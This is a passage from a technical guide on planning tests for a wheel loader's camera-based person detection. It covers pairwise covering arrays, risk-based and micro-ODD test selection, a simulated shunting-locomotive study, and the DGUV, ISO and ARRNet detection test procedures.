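B A C C
C B A C
```

Any array that includes two three-level factors needs at least nine rows, because those factors have nine pairs of levels and each row contains only one of them. The loader needs more than nine. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) reports a computer classification of the small arrays, which contains none with 12 rows for eight three-level factors. The loader would therefore need at least 13 conditions if there were no rules. It needs at least 12 with the rules, because seven of the three-level factors have no rules among themselves and the classification contains no 11-row array for even six.

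The nine rows can be extended to all ten factors in three steps:

1. The team sorts the factors into four groups: posture, movement and distance; clothing and light; airborne matter, background and occlusion; manoeuvre and lens state. It assigns one column of the array to each group, and the factors in a group change together. The nine resulting conditions cover every pair of levels from different groups. Manoeuvre and lens state have only two levels, so their column has three spare rows, which supply the missing combinations of these two factors.
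2. Most pairs within the other groups are still missing. Dark clothing, for example, has so far occurred only at 20 lux. Six more conditions mix the levels within each group.
3. Because of the rules, these six conditions cannot hold all the permitted pairs of posture, movement and distance. One pair is left over, a person walking across at 10 m, and it needs a sixteenth condition.

The result is the following illustrative set.

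| No. | Posture | Movement | Distance | Clothing | Light | Air | Background | Hidden part | Manoeuvre | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing | Towards | 10 m | Dark | 20 lux | Clear | Pale gravel | None | Straight | Clean |
| 2 | Crouching | Across | 3.5 m | High-vis | Overcast | Rain | Wet gravel | Legs | Straight | Clean |
| 3 | Lying | Still | 6 m | Beige | Low sun | Dust | Machines | Legs, torso | Straight | Clean |
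| 4 | Standing | Towards | 10 m | High-vis | Overcast | Dust | Machines | Legs, torso | Curve | Soiled |
| 5 | Crouching | Across | 3.5 m | Beige | Low sun | Clear | Pale gravel | None | Curve | Soiled |
| 6 | Lying | Still | 6 m | Dark | 20 lux | Rain | Wet gravel | Legs | Curve | Soiled |
| 7 | Standing | Towards | 10 m | Beige | Low sun | Rain | Wet gravel | Legs | Straight | Soiled |
| 8 | Crouching | Across | 3.5 m | Dark | 20 lux | Dust | Machines | Legs, torso | Curve | Clean |
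| 9 | Lying | Still | 6 m | High-vis | Overcast | Clear | Pale gravel | None | Straight | Soiled |
| 10 | Lying | Still | 3.5 m | Dark | Overcast | Clear | Wet gravel | Legs, torso | Curve | Clean |
| 11 | Lying | Still | 10 m | High-vis | Low sun | Rain | Machines | None | Straight | Soiled |
| 12 | Standing | Still | 3.5 m | Beige | 20 lux | Dust | Pale gravel | Legs | Curve | Soiled |
| 13 | Standing | Across | 6 m | Dark | Low sun | Clear | Machines | Legs | Straight | Clean |
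| 14 | Crouching | Towards | 6 m | Beige | Overcast | Dust | Wet gravel | None | Curve | Clean |
| 15 | Crouching | Still | 10 m | High-vis | 20 lux | Rain | Pale gravel | Legs, torso | Straight | Clean |
| 16 | Not lying | Across | 10 m | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |

Testing these 16 conditions takes less than three hours at ten minutes each. The set may not be the smallest possible, but it has only four more conditions than the lower limit. Anyone can check the set by choosing two columns and looking for all their permitted combinations.

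### Covering three or more levels at once

Three-way coverage requires every permitted combination of three levels from different factors to occur at least once, and four-way coverage does the same for four. Mathematicians call a list of conditions that achieves this a covering array, and the number of levels covered together its strength. Three factors with three levels each have 27 combinations, so three-way coverage needs at least 27 conditions, and four-way coverage needs at least 81. Published arrays give upper limits on the number needed. Colbourn and colleagues found 45 rows that cover all triples of 12 three-level factors and 183 rows that cover all quadruples of 11. Both arrays have enough columns for the loader's ten factors, although rows that break a rule would need replacing.

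The size of a set depends much more on the number of levels than on the number of factors. Colbourn prints 13 rows that cover all triples of ten two-level factors. Grömping gives a pairwise set of just 20 rows for 41 factors (three with four levels, eight with three and thirty with two). If the loader's team has to cut tests, merging two levels that behave alike will usually remove more of them than dropping a factor.

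NIST notes that the smallest possible sizes of covering arrays are generally unknown, except for pairwise coverage of two-level factors. For years, the usual reference for the best known sizes was the tables kept by Charles Colbourn at Arizona State University. Grömping (2026) reports in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* that the tables disappeared from the university's website in 2025, after Colbourn retired, but that copies survive in the Internet Archive and in her own online repository. The tables list sizes but do not include the arrays themselves, though NIST offers arrays for download. A downloaded array does not reflect the yard's rules, so a generator that accepts rules as input, such as Microsoft's open-source PICT, is more practical.

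### What pairwise coverage assumes

The method assumes that one or two levels are enough to cause most failures. The evidence for this comes from conventional software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. That range includes combinations larger than pairs. Conventional programs also have explicit branches that a particular pair of inputs can trigger. A neural network has no such branches for individual scene conditions, so its failures may not follow the same pattern.

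A failure can require three factor levels at once. For example, a fitter in high-visibility clothing stands behind the loader at 20 lux, and a film of dust and drops covers the lens. His reflective strips send the reversing lamp's light straight back to the camera, where the film spreads it across the image until his silhouette disappears. Dark clothing would return hardly any light, the lamp would add little in daylight, and a clean lens would not spread the glare.

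The table contains each pair of factors from this failure, but never all three together. Conditions 4, 9 and 11 combine high-visibility clothing with a soiled lens, and conditions 6 and 12 combine 20 lux with a soiled lens. Condition 15 combines high-visibility clothing with 20 lux, but the lens is clean. The function could pass all these conditions and still miss the fitter. The lens state in condition 15 was a free choice, and the team would have found this failure if it had chosen "soiled".

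Each condition with ten factors contains 120 triples, so 16 conditions can cover at most 1,920 (about 75%) of the 2,551 permitted triples. The team can use the free cells of condition 16 to add a triple it is concerned about, such as the one with the fitter. It can also add randomly chosen conditions, a common supplement according to *Requirements-driven Test Generation*.

How the team divides the factors also determines what a covering set guarantees. *M³-Test* (2026), a paper on testing systems that answer questions about pictures, makes this point about altered images and texts. If a tester treats each altered image as one level of a single factor, two-way coverage requires every altered image to appear with every altered text. Separating the type of alteration from its strength lets a smaller set satisfy two-way coverage, but no longer guarantees all of those pairings.

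Kidd and Spivey's crash-avoidance trials showed that the effect of clothing can depend on light, so these two factors deserve closer attention. If the loader's team merges them into one factor with nine levels, pairwise coverage includes every combination of clothing, light and any third factor, including the combination with the fitter. This requires at least 27 conditions instead of 16.

Pairwise coverage also relies on a failure appearing every time the factor levels that cause it are combined. A network may miss a person in one trial out of four under the same nominal condition, so a single pass in each row is weak evidence. The 16 conditions also do not resemble an ordinary shift, so the miss rate across them does not estimate the miss rate in use.

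### Results with vision datasets

The best-documented application to camera images is in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses ten factors, including time of day, fog, street condition and contrast with the background, to describe a child crossing a junction in front of a car. These factors have 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after excluding those in which a wet or icy road shows no reflections. From these, PICT generated 21 test cases for pairwise coverage, 73 for three-way coverage and 210 for four-way coverage.

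They also compared planned selection with random selection. Eight existing scenarios covered 175 of the 321 possible pairs, and PICT needed 15 more to cover the rest. In repeated random draws, sets of 21 test cases missed about 28 pairs, sets of 50 missed about three, and sets of 100 sometimes missed one or two. Random selection would also leave gaps in the yard. If 16 conditions are chosen at random, a given pair of levels from two unrestricted three-level factors has a (8/9)¹⁶ ≈ 15% chance of being missed.

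In another experiment, the researchers added a factor after they had generated the test cases. A model of roads and lanes with 15 factors needed 420 test cases. When they added road friction with four levels, a newly generated set was no larger. If they kept the old test cases, which had all used normal friction, they needed 63 more. When they gave the old cases random friction values instead, they usually needed no more. The loader's team can prepare for later additions by varying factors that are not yet in the catalogue, such as the direction of the floodlight, and recording their values for each trial.

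Gladisch and colleagues then measured two public collections of street images. They used the presence or absence of each type of object, such as a tunnel or a bus, as a factor.

| Collection | Images | Pairs to cover | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training images | 2,307 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation images | 464 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV, an Audi collection | 10,557 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

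For Cityscapes, 13 well-chosen combinations would cover every pair of values, but more than two thousand pictures left about a tenth of the pairs uncovered. Some gaps are harmless because the model included labels, such as "ego vehicle", that have the same value in every picture. But the lack of tunnels in the validation images is a real gap, because those images can't be used to test how a network performs in a tunnel.

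These experiments measure how well a test set covers the model, not how many failures it finds. *M³-Test* cites research in which tests that activated more of a network's neurons did not reliably find more defects, so it judges a test set by the failures it exposes. A team with a simulator could do the same by running its pairwise set and a random set of equal size, then counting the misses in each.

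Later researchers have used coverage to compare datasets as well as to choose tests. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) treats the combinations in a dataset as a mathematical set. A team can then list the combinations that occur in its test pictures but not in its training pictures. If the loader fails only on those combinations, more training pictures may help.

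Testers can also alter existing pictures instead of taking new ones. Kacker and Kuhn (2021) describe testing driving networks by applying combinations of basic image transformations to a starting image. Hartung, Botoeva and Koliousis (2026) proposed TestifAI, a framework for systematically exploring combinations of image changes. Large test sets are practical with this approach because a computer can blur and darken a picture in seconds. However, darkening a daytime photograph of the fitter does not make his strips reflect the reversing lamp.

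### Orthogonal arrays and classification trees

An orthogonal array contains every pair of levels the same number of times. In Grömping's nine rows, each pair occurs once. A covering array only has to contain each pair at least once, so every orthogonal array is also a covering array, but not every covering array is orthogonal.

The equal numbers help a team measure effects. If every clothing and light level occurs equally often with a clean and a soiled lens, the team can directly compare average detection distances for the two lens states, because neither had more dark jackets. The loader's 16 conditions don't allow such a simple comparison.

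This balance requires more tests. For the loader, the number of tests must be divisible by nine because of the three-level factors and by four because of the two-level ones, so at least 36 are needed. The rules also prevent a perfect balance, since "lying" and "walking" can never occur together as often as other pairs. An orthogonal array therefore suits measuring a few factors that combine freely, while a covering array suits searching a whole catalogue for failures.

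A classification tree is a diagram of the catalogue in which branches are factors and leaves are levels. A test condition takes one leaf from each factor that applies. The tree's shape can show dependencies. For example, if the movement branch is attached only to "standing" and "crouching", no test condition can combine walking with lying down. The tree doesn't determine how many conditions to test, so the team still needs a criterion such as pairwise coverage.

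Gladisch and colleagues used a Zwicky box, which is similar to the tree but flatter. It is a table with one row for each factor and its levels listed beside it. Vision experts and driving experts could fill in separate boxes and combine them later. For ten factors, a spreadsheet is enough for the loader's team.

### Selection by risk

Pairwise coverage treats all pairs alike, regardless of how dangerous they are. Risk-based selection ranks the combinations by risk and tests the highest-ranked ones. The EU project AWARD used this method to choose its tests when preparing three automated industrial vehicles and a forklift for work in bad weather. *Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report* (Kivikangas, Koskinen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

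They listed the elements of the ODD for each use and rated each element 0, 0.5 or 1 for exposure (how likely it is to occur) and severity (its impact when it does). A dry road, for example, received 1 for exposure and 0.5 for severity, while an icy road received 0.5 for exposure and 1 for severity. They then combined the elements in a matrix with more than 1,000 entries per use and removed combinations that cannot occur. They used the combined ratings to identify the most critical entries and based the test plan on these, together with essential basic tests such as stopping for an obstacle ahead.

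Anyone on the project can understand such ratings, but some of the judgements behind them are hidden. A road crossing received a higher severity than a plain street because a collision is more *probable* there, so the severity column also includes probability. Having only three values also produces many ties. If the loader's team multiplies the two ratings, a standing person (1 × 0.5) scores the same as a lying one (0.5 × 1), although the reasons for testing them are different.

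The conditions at the top of such a ranking also lack variety. If 20 lux, a soiled lens and dark clothing score highest, the 16 highest-ranked conditions will be close variations on that combination. The tests would miss a failure in overcast daylight with a clean lens, even if the loader operates mostly in those conditions.

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes another approach, used for lane detection, in which experts identify the key factors by a structured ranking and combinatorial coverage then supplies the test cases. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, start from possible defects and look for critical inputs. If the loader's team suspects that its network recognises people mainly by their legs, this approach leads to more tests of people whose legs are hidden.

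The loader's team should combine the two principles. It can enter its highest-risk conditions into the generator as fixed rows and let the software add the rows still needed for pairwise coverage. An inaccurate risk rating may then waste a few trials, but it can't remove a pair from the plan.

Whichever selection method is used, a factor level that makes the function fail on its own can hide the effects of the other factors. In AWARD's tests, heavy rain made several vehicles brake repeatedly for obstacles that did not exist, and the testers had to abandon many scenarios. Those trials therefore provided almost no information about how the vehicles respond to pedestrians in heavy rain. In the loader's set, seven of the first 15 conditions have a soiled lens. If a soiled lens alone makes the function fail, those seven conditions do not effectively test the other pairs they contain. The team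 should therefore test each difficult level by itself and fix any failures before it runs the combinations.

### Dividing the domain into micro-ODDs

All these methods select combinations from the whole domain. A team can instead choose a small section of the domain, called a micro-ODD, and test that section thoroughly.

For the loader, the first section might cover overcast daylight, clear air, pale gravel, a clean lens, straight reversing and a person standing, crouching or lying still. Only posture, clothing, distance and occlusion vary, each with three values, which gives 3⁴ = 81 conditions. The team can run all of them, which covers every combination of three or four factor values within the section.

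This reduces the initial testing because the manufacturer releases the function only for the sections it has tested and adds others later. Covering every section would still take 26,244 combinations, since the fixed factors have 324 combinations of their own and 324 × 81 = 26,244. The machine or its driver must also be able to tell when the machine leaves a released section. Boundaries between sections need their own tests, because a loader that reverses out of a dark shed into sunlight passes from one section to another within a second, while the camera is still adjusting its exposure.

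### The shunting locomotive at Munich North

*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) applied the idea to a shunting locomotive. The study, conducted at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used a simulation of the Munich North shunting yard and the institute's open-source driving software, KaITrain.

The researchers followed the KIT railway taxonomy and fixed one value or a narrow range under each heading. The locomotive's only task was to move from dead-end track 155 to track 112 and stop there. The weather was sunny with clean air and little wind, and the time was between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The only moving or unexpected objects were obstacles, which they represented by cubes. A 0.5 m cube corresponded to the smallest object the system must recognise, and a 3 m cube corresponded roughly to a freight wagon.

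They then divided the route into four scenarios, starting a new one wherever the track layout changed:

- **Scenario I:** a straight track with a signal. The locomotive must stop at red, and stop for a cube on its track.
- **Scenario II:** the first switch, where another track leaves to the right. The locomotive must stop for a cube on its own track but pass one standing clear on the neighbouring track.
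- **Scenario III:** a further track leaves to the left, and the same criteria apply.
- **Scenario IV:** the third switch and the destination. The locomotive must also stop by itself in track 112.

These scenarios produced eight variants, with and without cubes on the various tracks. The researchers ran each variant with seven cube edge lengths, from 0 m (no cube) to 3 m in steps of 0.5 m, for 56 runs. Software generated the images and sensor data, KaITrain decided whether to drive or stop, and a vehicle model fed the resulting speed back into the scene.

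KaITrain used lidar, not a camera, to find the obstacles. It groups neighbouring laser points into clusters and treats a cluster with enough points as an object, without trying to identify it. If the object reaches into the clearance gauge, the space a train needs along its track, the locomotive stops.

KaITrain reliably detected cubes smaller than 2 m, but detection became intermittent as cube size increased, and with its default settings the software did not cluster the larger cubes at all. A train using it could therefore stop for a crate but hit a wagon. A team that tested only the smallest object, assuming that larger ones are easier to detect, would have missed this failure.

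The locomotive also stopped for cubes that stood clear of its path on a neighbouring track. The cause was KaITrain's digital map, which describes 1.5 km of track by only 27 points. If the points are evenly spaced, they lie about 58 m apart. On a curve with a radius of 200 m (an illustrative figure), a straight line between two such points departs from the real track by up to

58²/(8 × 200) ≈ 2.1 m

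An error of this size can easily place a neighbouring cube inside the clearance gauge. The effect weakened as the track ahead became straighter.

Two more defects were unrelated to obstacles. A status message reported the wrong signal setting although the software had detected the signal correctly, and the locomotive drove through its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there. Simulating the whole journey exposed the missing stop, which a test of the detection software alone would not have revealed.

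The study is good evidence that testing a narrow section can expose basic defects quickly. It provides little evidence about the safety of the finished locomotive, since the researchers tested one route in one kind of weather and entirely in simulation. They also use the term "micro-ODD" inconsistently, first describing one micro-ODD with four scenarios and later calling each of the four sections a micro-ODD. A manufacturer would have to choose one definition before claiming that it had finished testing a micro-ODD.

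### Generic shapes or realistic targets

Schäfer and Cichon argue for testing with cubes because no list of realistic obstacles can be complete. A list containing a deer, a pallet and a bicycle, for example, still leaves out a fallen sign. They also consider obstacle classification by machine learning not yet ready for licensing, so they base the decision to stop on whether an obstacle is present, regardless of its type. For such a system, a few sizes of cube may represent many different objects.

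The loader's function, by contrast, has to recognise people and ignore gravel heaps, so it should drive past a cube. A test with a cube can therefore reveal a false stop, but it can't show whether the function recognises people. A cube has no posture or clothing, and Kidd and Spivey found that clothing alone can determine whether a car brakes.

AWARD used more realistic objects, including adult and child dummies, a dummy car, a suitcase, fences and pallets. One truck did not react to a pallet 14.4 cm high. The forklift, whose collision detection relied on a stereo camera, failed to detect objects 29 cm and 39 cm high. Tests using only cubes of 0.5 m and larger would have missed both problems. The forklift's result should interest the loader's team, because a person lying flat is about 30 cm high. It doesn't show how a person detector would perform, though, since the forklift could not distinguish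 between types of object.

The loader's team therefore needs human-shaped targets for every condition in its table. It can still use boxes of known size to measure where the camera's view begins and how much of a person a stockpile hides, because these results depend only on geometry. It can also use boxes in the colours of work clothing to provoke false stops. If the manufacturer later adds a lidar that stops the loader for any large object, the team can test that sensor with cubes and should include some as large as a lorry.

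## Writing and running the concrete test cases

Row 13 of the loader's table describes an upright person in dark clothing who walks across the path 6 m behind the loader. The sun is low, the air is clear, parked machines form the background, something hides the person's legs, and the loader reverses straight with a clean lens. Two teams could follow this row correctly and get opposite results, because it does not specify when the person appears, where the sun is relative to the parked machines, or what counts as a pass. The test case has to specify all three before the test starts.

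### Row 13 as a test case

All values in this table are illustrative.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Target | Adult dummy, 1.75 m tall, in black cotton jacket and trousers |
| Pose | Upright, side-on to the camera, arms hanging |
| Movement | 1.5 m/s at right angles to the loader's path, which is 2.5 m wide |
| Moment of appearance | The dummy comes out from behind a screen 0.5 m beside the path and enters the path when the loader's rear edge is 6 m from the walking line |
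| Concealment | Foam board 0.6 m high, 0.3 m in front of the walking line |
| Background | Parked machines up to 3.5 m high, 10 m beyond the walking line |
| Light | Sun 9° to 11° above the horizon and straight behind the dummy; lux measured on the ground |
| Air and ground | No visible dust; level, dry gravel |
| Camera | 2.0 m above the ground; view from 50° below to 20° above the horizontal; freshly wiped lens |
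| Loader | Reversing straight at 10 km/h |
| Expected reaction | The loader stops by itself and stays still until the driver releases it |
| Time limit | The image that triggers the stop comes within 1.0 s of the dummy entering the path |
| Pass criterion | The rear edge comes to rest at least 0.5 m short of the walking line |
| Record | Camera images, detections with confidence scores, speed, distances, light, software version, video from the side |

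The loader needs 3.2 m to stop with the required margin. From 6 m away, its rear edge reaches that distance in about 1.0 s, which sets the time limit. At ten images per second, the software has about ten images in which to find and confirm the dummy.

### Details that decide the result

The criterion requires the loader to stop and measures the gap to the walking line. If it only required the loader not to touch the dummy, a loader with its camera unplugged would pass. The dummy takes 1.7 s to cross the path, and a loader that never brakes covers 4.6 m in that time, so it is still 1.4 m away when the dummy steps clear.

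The catalogue also doesn't specify when the distance should be 6 m. The team chose the moment the dummy enters the path. If the team instead timed the dummy to meet the loader on the centre line, the dummy would still be 2.0 m outside the path when the loader was 6 m away. It would enter the path when the loader was only 2.3 m away, too close to stop in time. To pass, the function would have to react while the dummy was about half a metre outside the path and walking inwards. Both timings fit row 13, but the second also tests whether the decision stage accounts for people who are about to enter the path, so the team should run both as separate test cases.

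The parked machines can block the sun. A machine 3.5 m high rises 1.5 m above the camera and hides a sun 10° above the horizon if it is closer to the camera than

1.5/tan 10° ≈ 8.5 m

If the team parked a lorry 4 m beyond the walking line, the loader would drive into the lorry's shadow during the trial. The team would then learn little about the effect of low sun, even though the sun's height and the background both matched the row.

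The share of the dummy that the foam board hides depends on the camera's distance and height. With the camera 2 m high, the board covers the lowest 30% of the dummy's height at a distance of 6 m, as the catalogue requires, but 26% at 3.2 m. With the camera 4 m high, it would cover 24% even at 6 m. The record must therefore include the board's size and position as well as the percentage.

"Dark clothing" is an imprecise description. According to *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues, 2021), the standard for pedestrian dummies in car tests, ISO 19206-2, specifies clothing that reflects 40 to 60% of near-infrared light, while the standard for driverless industrial trucks requires 2 to 6%. Meltebrink and his colleagues had to change their dummy's clothes when they built a test stand for sensors on farm machines, and they chose a black cotton that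 reflected less than 2% of both near-infrared and visible light. If the loader's camera is sensitive to infrared, a car-test dummy in a jacket that looks black may appear bright to it.

The tester also chooses the walking speed. Meltebrink and colleagues moved their dummy at 2.3 m/s, which they report is faster than over 80% of pedestrians. If someone walks towards the loader at that speed instead of 1.5 m/s, the detection distance with margin grows from 5.3 m to about 6.5 m, so a trial that starts at 6 m would be impossible to pass.

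The catalogue gives a distance but no sideways position for people who stand still. The team should place some of them near the edges of the path, because a wide-angle lens distorts the image more there than in the middle.

Finally, the team should run row 13 once without the dummy. If the loader stops for the foam board or a parked machine, its stop in the main trial does not show that it recognised a person.

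### Live people behind a stationary machine

A live person can crouch, turn round and carry a sheet of plywood as a fitter would, but must not stand behind a moving loader whose brakes depend on the function under test. A physical trial can therefore use a live person or a moving machine, but not both.

DGUV Test, the testing and certification arm of the German accident insurers, specifies tests with a live person in *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (GS-BAU-71, 2026). The tests place the person at many points in the warning area, the part of the camera's range in which the system must warn. At a minimum, this area starts 1 m behind the machine, where it is 4.5 m wide, and fans out to 10 m from the sensor.

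| Target | Positions | Variations | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in full view | At least 20, including three at the nearest and three at the farthest distance | Standing or kneeling; facing the sensor, side-on or from behind; with and without high-visibility vest and helmet | Detection and warning in every trial |
| Person about one third concealed | At least 10, including two at the nearest and two at the farthest distance | Upright only; cover from the side or at various heights; with and without vest and helmet | Detection and warning in every trial |
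| Cylinder 80 to 100 cm high | At least 10, including two at the nearest and two at the farthest distance | With and without a covering in high-visibility colour | No detection as a person and no warning in any trial |

This adds up to at least 80 trials, and a single miss or false warning fails the system. Before each trial, the tester covers and then uncovers the sensor so that the target appears suddenly and the software cannot rely on earlier images. The screen beside the path has the same purpose in row 13.

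The detection time must not exceed 300 ms, during which the loader would travel 0.83 m. The tester can take this time from the manufacturer's documentation instead of measuring it, provided that no delay is noticeable in the practical test. But the loader's team should measure it, because any extra delay adds to the stopping distance.

Sorting the conditions into the four-part split, with the additional heading from the loader's catalogue, shows what the procedure leaves out.

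| Heading | Varied | Fixed | Excluded or not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Height from 1.50 to 1.90 m; vest and helmet | Everyday clothing | Children |
| Activities | Standing and kneeling; a slow approach to measure the range | Stationary machine | Lying down; walking across the path; a reversing machine |
| Environment | 50 to 80,000 lux; spot checks in artificial light | Flat ground | Heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke; low sun; particular backgrounds |
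| Sensors | Spot checks of low and high mounting, ideally from 1 to 4 m | Sensor covered, then uncovered | Dirty lens |
| Relation of actor and sensor | Position | About one third concealed in the second series | More than about one third concealed |

The procedure excludes heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke and does not mention a dirty lens, so the loader's team learns nothing about any of these conditions from a pass.

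The required combinations also have gaps. They include a kneeling person only in full view and never at the nearest distance. The procedure therefore does not test for a fitter kneeling right behind the loader, half hidden by a wheel, although it covers kneeling, short distances and concealment separately.

Little of the loader's plan overlaps with this procedure. Of the first 15 rows in its table, all but rows 2 and 13 include a lying person, 20 lux, dust or a soiled lens, and in those two rows the loader moves while the person walks across. DGUV Test examines far more positions than the loader's plan, which has only three distances. The team could run the DGUV Test trials first, then use its own rows to cover what they omit.

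A stationary machine also makes the images easier to interpret. Suppose the loader reverses at 10 km/h in a curve with a radius of 5.5 m, and the camera exposes each image for 20 ms in poor light. The camera turns by about 0.6° during each exposure, which blurs the image by about 6 pixels, and a person 10 m away is only 31 pixels wide. When the loader is stationary, this blur disappears, along with the vibration and the dust from the wheels.

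KAN, the body that represents occupational safety interests in German standardisation, asks for a wider range of targets. In its position on driverless farm machinery, KAN (2025) wants test dummies that can represent adults and children in everyday clothing, in postures that include standing, kneeling and lying. The lying posture matters most for the loader's team, because a closed yard has few children but fitters lie down behind machines.

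### Warning the driver or stopping the machine

GS-BAU-71 assesses a system that warns the driver. The pass criterion requires only a detection and a warning, so a system can pass without being connected to the brakes. If the driver takes 1 s to react, the loader travels another 2.8 m, which roughly doubles the total stopping distance.

A companion document, GS-BAU-70, places such systems in a wider scheme. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026) distinguish five classes:

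- **A:** informs the driver, for example with a camera image.
- **B:** warns the driver, for example when it recognises a person.
- **C:** intervenes, for example by braking, but is not part of the machine's risk reduction.
- **D:** intervenes and is part of the risk reduction.
- **E:** operates fully automatically, without the user being able to override it. The test principles do not cover this class.

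The loader's function belongs in class D because the manufacturer relies on it to stop the machine. It must therefore meet functional safety requirements, such as those of ISO 13849-1, which class B systems do not have to meet. DGUV Test also states that its principles for assistance systems are not sufficient alone when a system provides legally required risk reduction. A certificate under GS-BAU-71 would be useful evidence about the camera but would not establish that the loader stops safely.

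GS-BAU-70 allows a more demanding plan. The testing body writes the test plan from the manufacturer's documents and bases the set-up on the manufacturer's risk evaluation. It also sets individual reliability criteria, which can include detection rates, the number of repetitions and the environmental conditions. The loader's manufacturer could submit its ODD and its 16 rows when the plan is being written and ask the testing body to include the missing conditions.

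The trials in GS-BAU-71 are modelled on an annex of ISO 16001, the international standard for detection systems on earth-moving machinery. The standard's 2017 edition, *Earth-moving machinery*, also covers systems that warn the operator and sets the same 300 ms limit. It requires both a visible and an audible warning, and the system must continuously check itself for faults such as a broken wire or a short circuit.

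ISO's warnings about cameras that recognise people by their shape match the loader catalogue's entries on unusual postures, unusual clothing and dirt on the lens. ISO also mentions unfavourable viewing angles.

### Dummies and moving machines

ARRNet, a British network for the regulation of farm robots, has a test procedure for small robots (footprint below 2 m²) in places such as polytunnels. The procedure begins with two easier tests, the first on recorded images and the second with the robot stationary. Only a robot that passes both goes on to tests in motion, which cover stopping and collision avoidance.

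The live detection test in ARRNet's *HRI* (2025) resembles the German one. The robot stands on or beside a path 10 to 20 m long while people, dummies, trolleys or boxes appear in its sensors' view. People wear light, dark or high-visibility clothing, and may carry a tray or box or be partly hidden. An observer records whether the robot signals a detection. The tester then varies distance, angle, light and concealment, and calculates the detection rate for each scenario and overall. ARRNet sets no minimum rate for this test, so someone has to set one before the robot moves on.

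ARRNet specifies a narrow light range for an outdoor procedure, 100 to 1,000 lux for vision-based systems, following a standard for service robots. The loader's overcast daylight is 10,000 lux, ten times the upper limit. The procedure also requires firm, dry ground and an air temperature between 10 and 30 °C. A team using it for the gravel yard could keep the sequence of tests but would have to replace most of the environmental conditions.

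In the final test, the robot drives at about 0.5 to 1.0 m/s towards an obstacle that stands still or moves sideways at up to 1 m/s. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025) requires at least five repetitions of each trial and these results:

- detection in at least 95% of trials
- no more than 0.5 s from detection to the control action
- at least 300 mm of clearance
- a stop within 50 mm of the calculated point
- no collisions

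Five repetitions make 95% a strict requirement, since one miss in five already lowers the rate to 80%.

The reaction time requirement is less strict than it appears because timing starts at detection. A robot that fails to detect a dummy for three seconds and then reacts in 0.2 s meets the requirement, and only the clearance can reveal the late detection. For the loader, timing therefore starts when the dummy enters the path.

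Copying a time from a slow robot to a fast loader can make a test much easier. ARRNet's moving obstacles enter the path 5 s before the robot arrives, when a robot at 1 m/s is 5 m away. The loader travels 13.9 m in 5 s, so a dummy that appeared this early would be beyond the specified 10 m. In row 13, the loader would reach the walking line after only 2.2 s.

Outdoor moving trials also depend on the weather and the time of day. At 50° north around the equinox, the sun takes about 13 minutes to sink from 11° to 9°. At ten minutes per trial, the team can run row 13 once in the evening, and once in the morning if it turns the set-up round. Five of the first 15 rows have low sun, so running each once takes at least two and a half clear days. The team may need weeks to find the right conditions for the whole pairwise set, even though the testing itself takes less than three hours.

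### A test stand that waits for the weather

Meltebrink and colleagues built a permanent test stand on a farm, between a silo and a field, so that nobody has to wait on site for conditions such as fog. One motorised gantry moves the sensors and another moves a dummy of a child aged six or seven, each within an area of 4 × 4 m. Trials start automatically at a set time or when a weather station and a visibility meter detect a change in conditions. The stand is designed to run day and night for a year.

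The test setup was built for an autonomous feed mixer with a top speed of 2 m/s. The sensors move at that speed and the dummy at 2.3 m/s, with a positioning accuracy of 1 mm. The computer records every 3 ms whether each sensor system detects the dummy, which gives a measuring point every 6 mm at the sensors' speed. The dummy zigzags through the area from the side and from the front, and the points form a map of where the system detected it under the current conditions.

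The researchers then overlay the maps for different weather classes. If a system misses the dummy inside its detection area or reports one where there is none, they mark that class as safety-critical and exclude it for that system. This links the test to the ODD, because each excluded class becomes a condition in which the machine must not rely on that sensor alone. Another type of sensor may cover that condition.

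The article describes the method and the stand but contains no detection results. Most of the 15 systems were lidar, radar or ultrasonic sensors, and only two were cameras, one measuring depth by the travel time of light and the other by stereo vision. The stand can cover an area up to 5.75 m long, so it could test the loader's 3.5 m level but not 6 or 10 m. Meltebrink and colleagues also note that a year does not include every kind of extreme weather, and they suggest using a climate chamber for those conditions. They consider a further test on the actual machine absolutely necessary.

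Such a stand would be expensive to build and run for a single model of loader. It makes more sense for a test institute, or for a manufacturer that uses the same camera on several machines. A cheaper option for the loader's team would be to mount a camera on a mast in the yard and record the weather and a stationary dummy throughout the winter.

### Why the farm-machinery test cases fell short

A joint workshop of the VDMA and the AEF, an industry foundation for farm electronics, found the test cases in ISO 18497 insufficient. Happich and colleagues report this finding but do not list the defects. They say that the test cases came from other initiatives, including those of the French research institute INRAE and the Japanese organisation NARO. They also write that sensors face dust from straw and soil when it is dry, and mud, water droplets and fog when it is wet, and that vegetation ranges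 from bare soil to a standing crop. A short list of fixed test cases can hardly represent all these conditions.

The form of the standard suggests another reason. Part 4 of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), published a few months after the workshop, requires verification by methods that include tests and simulation. Its example test procedures, test objects and environmental influences are all in informative annexes, which manufacturers do not have to follow. ISO intends the series as general principles and expects standards for particular machines to add the details. A manufacturer that complies with the general standard therefore still has to decide which dummy, light and distance to use.

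Hummel and Hipp (2024), of the VDMA, announced a draft standard for autonomous soil-working machines, which was due to go to ISO in 2025. The VDMA's working group on sensors wants tests to cover complete systems, including the software and the safety-related functions, rather than the sensor alone.

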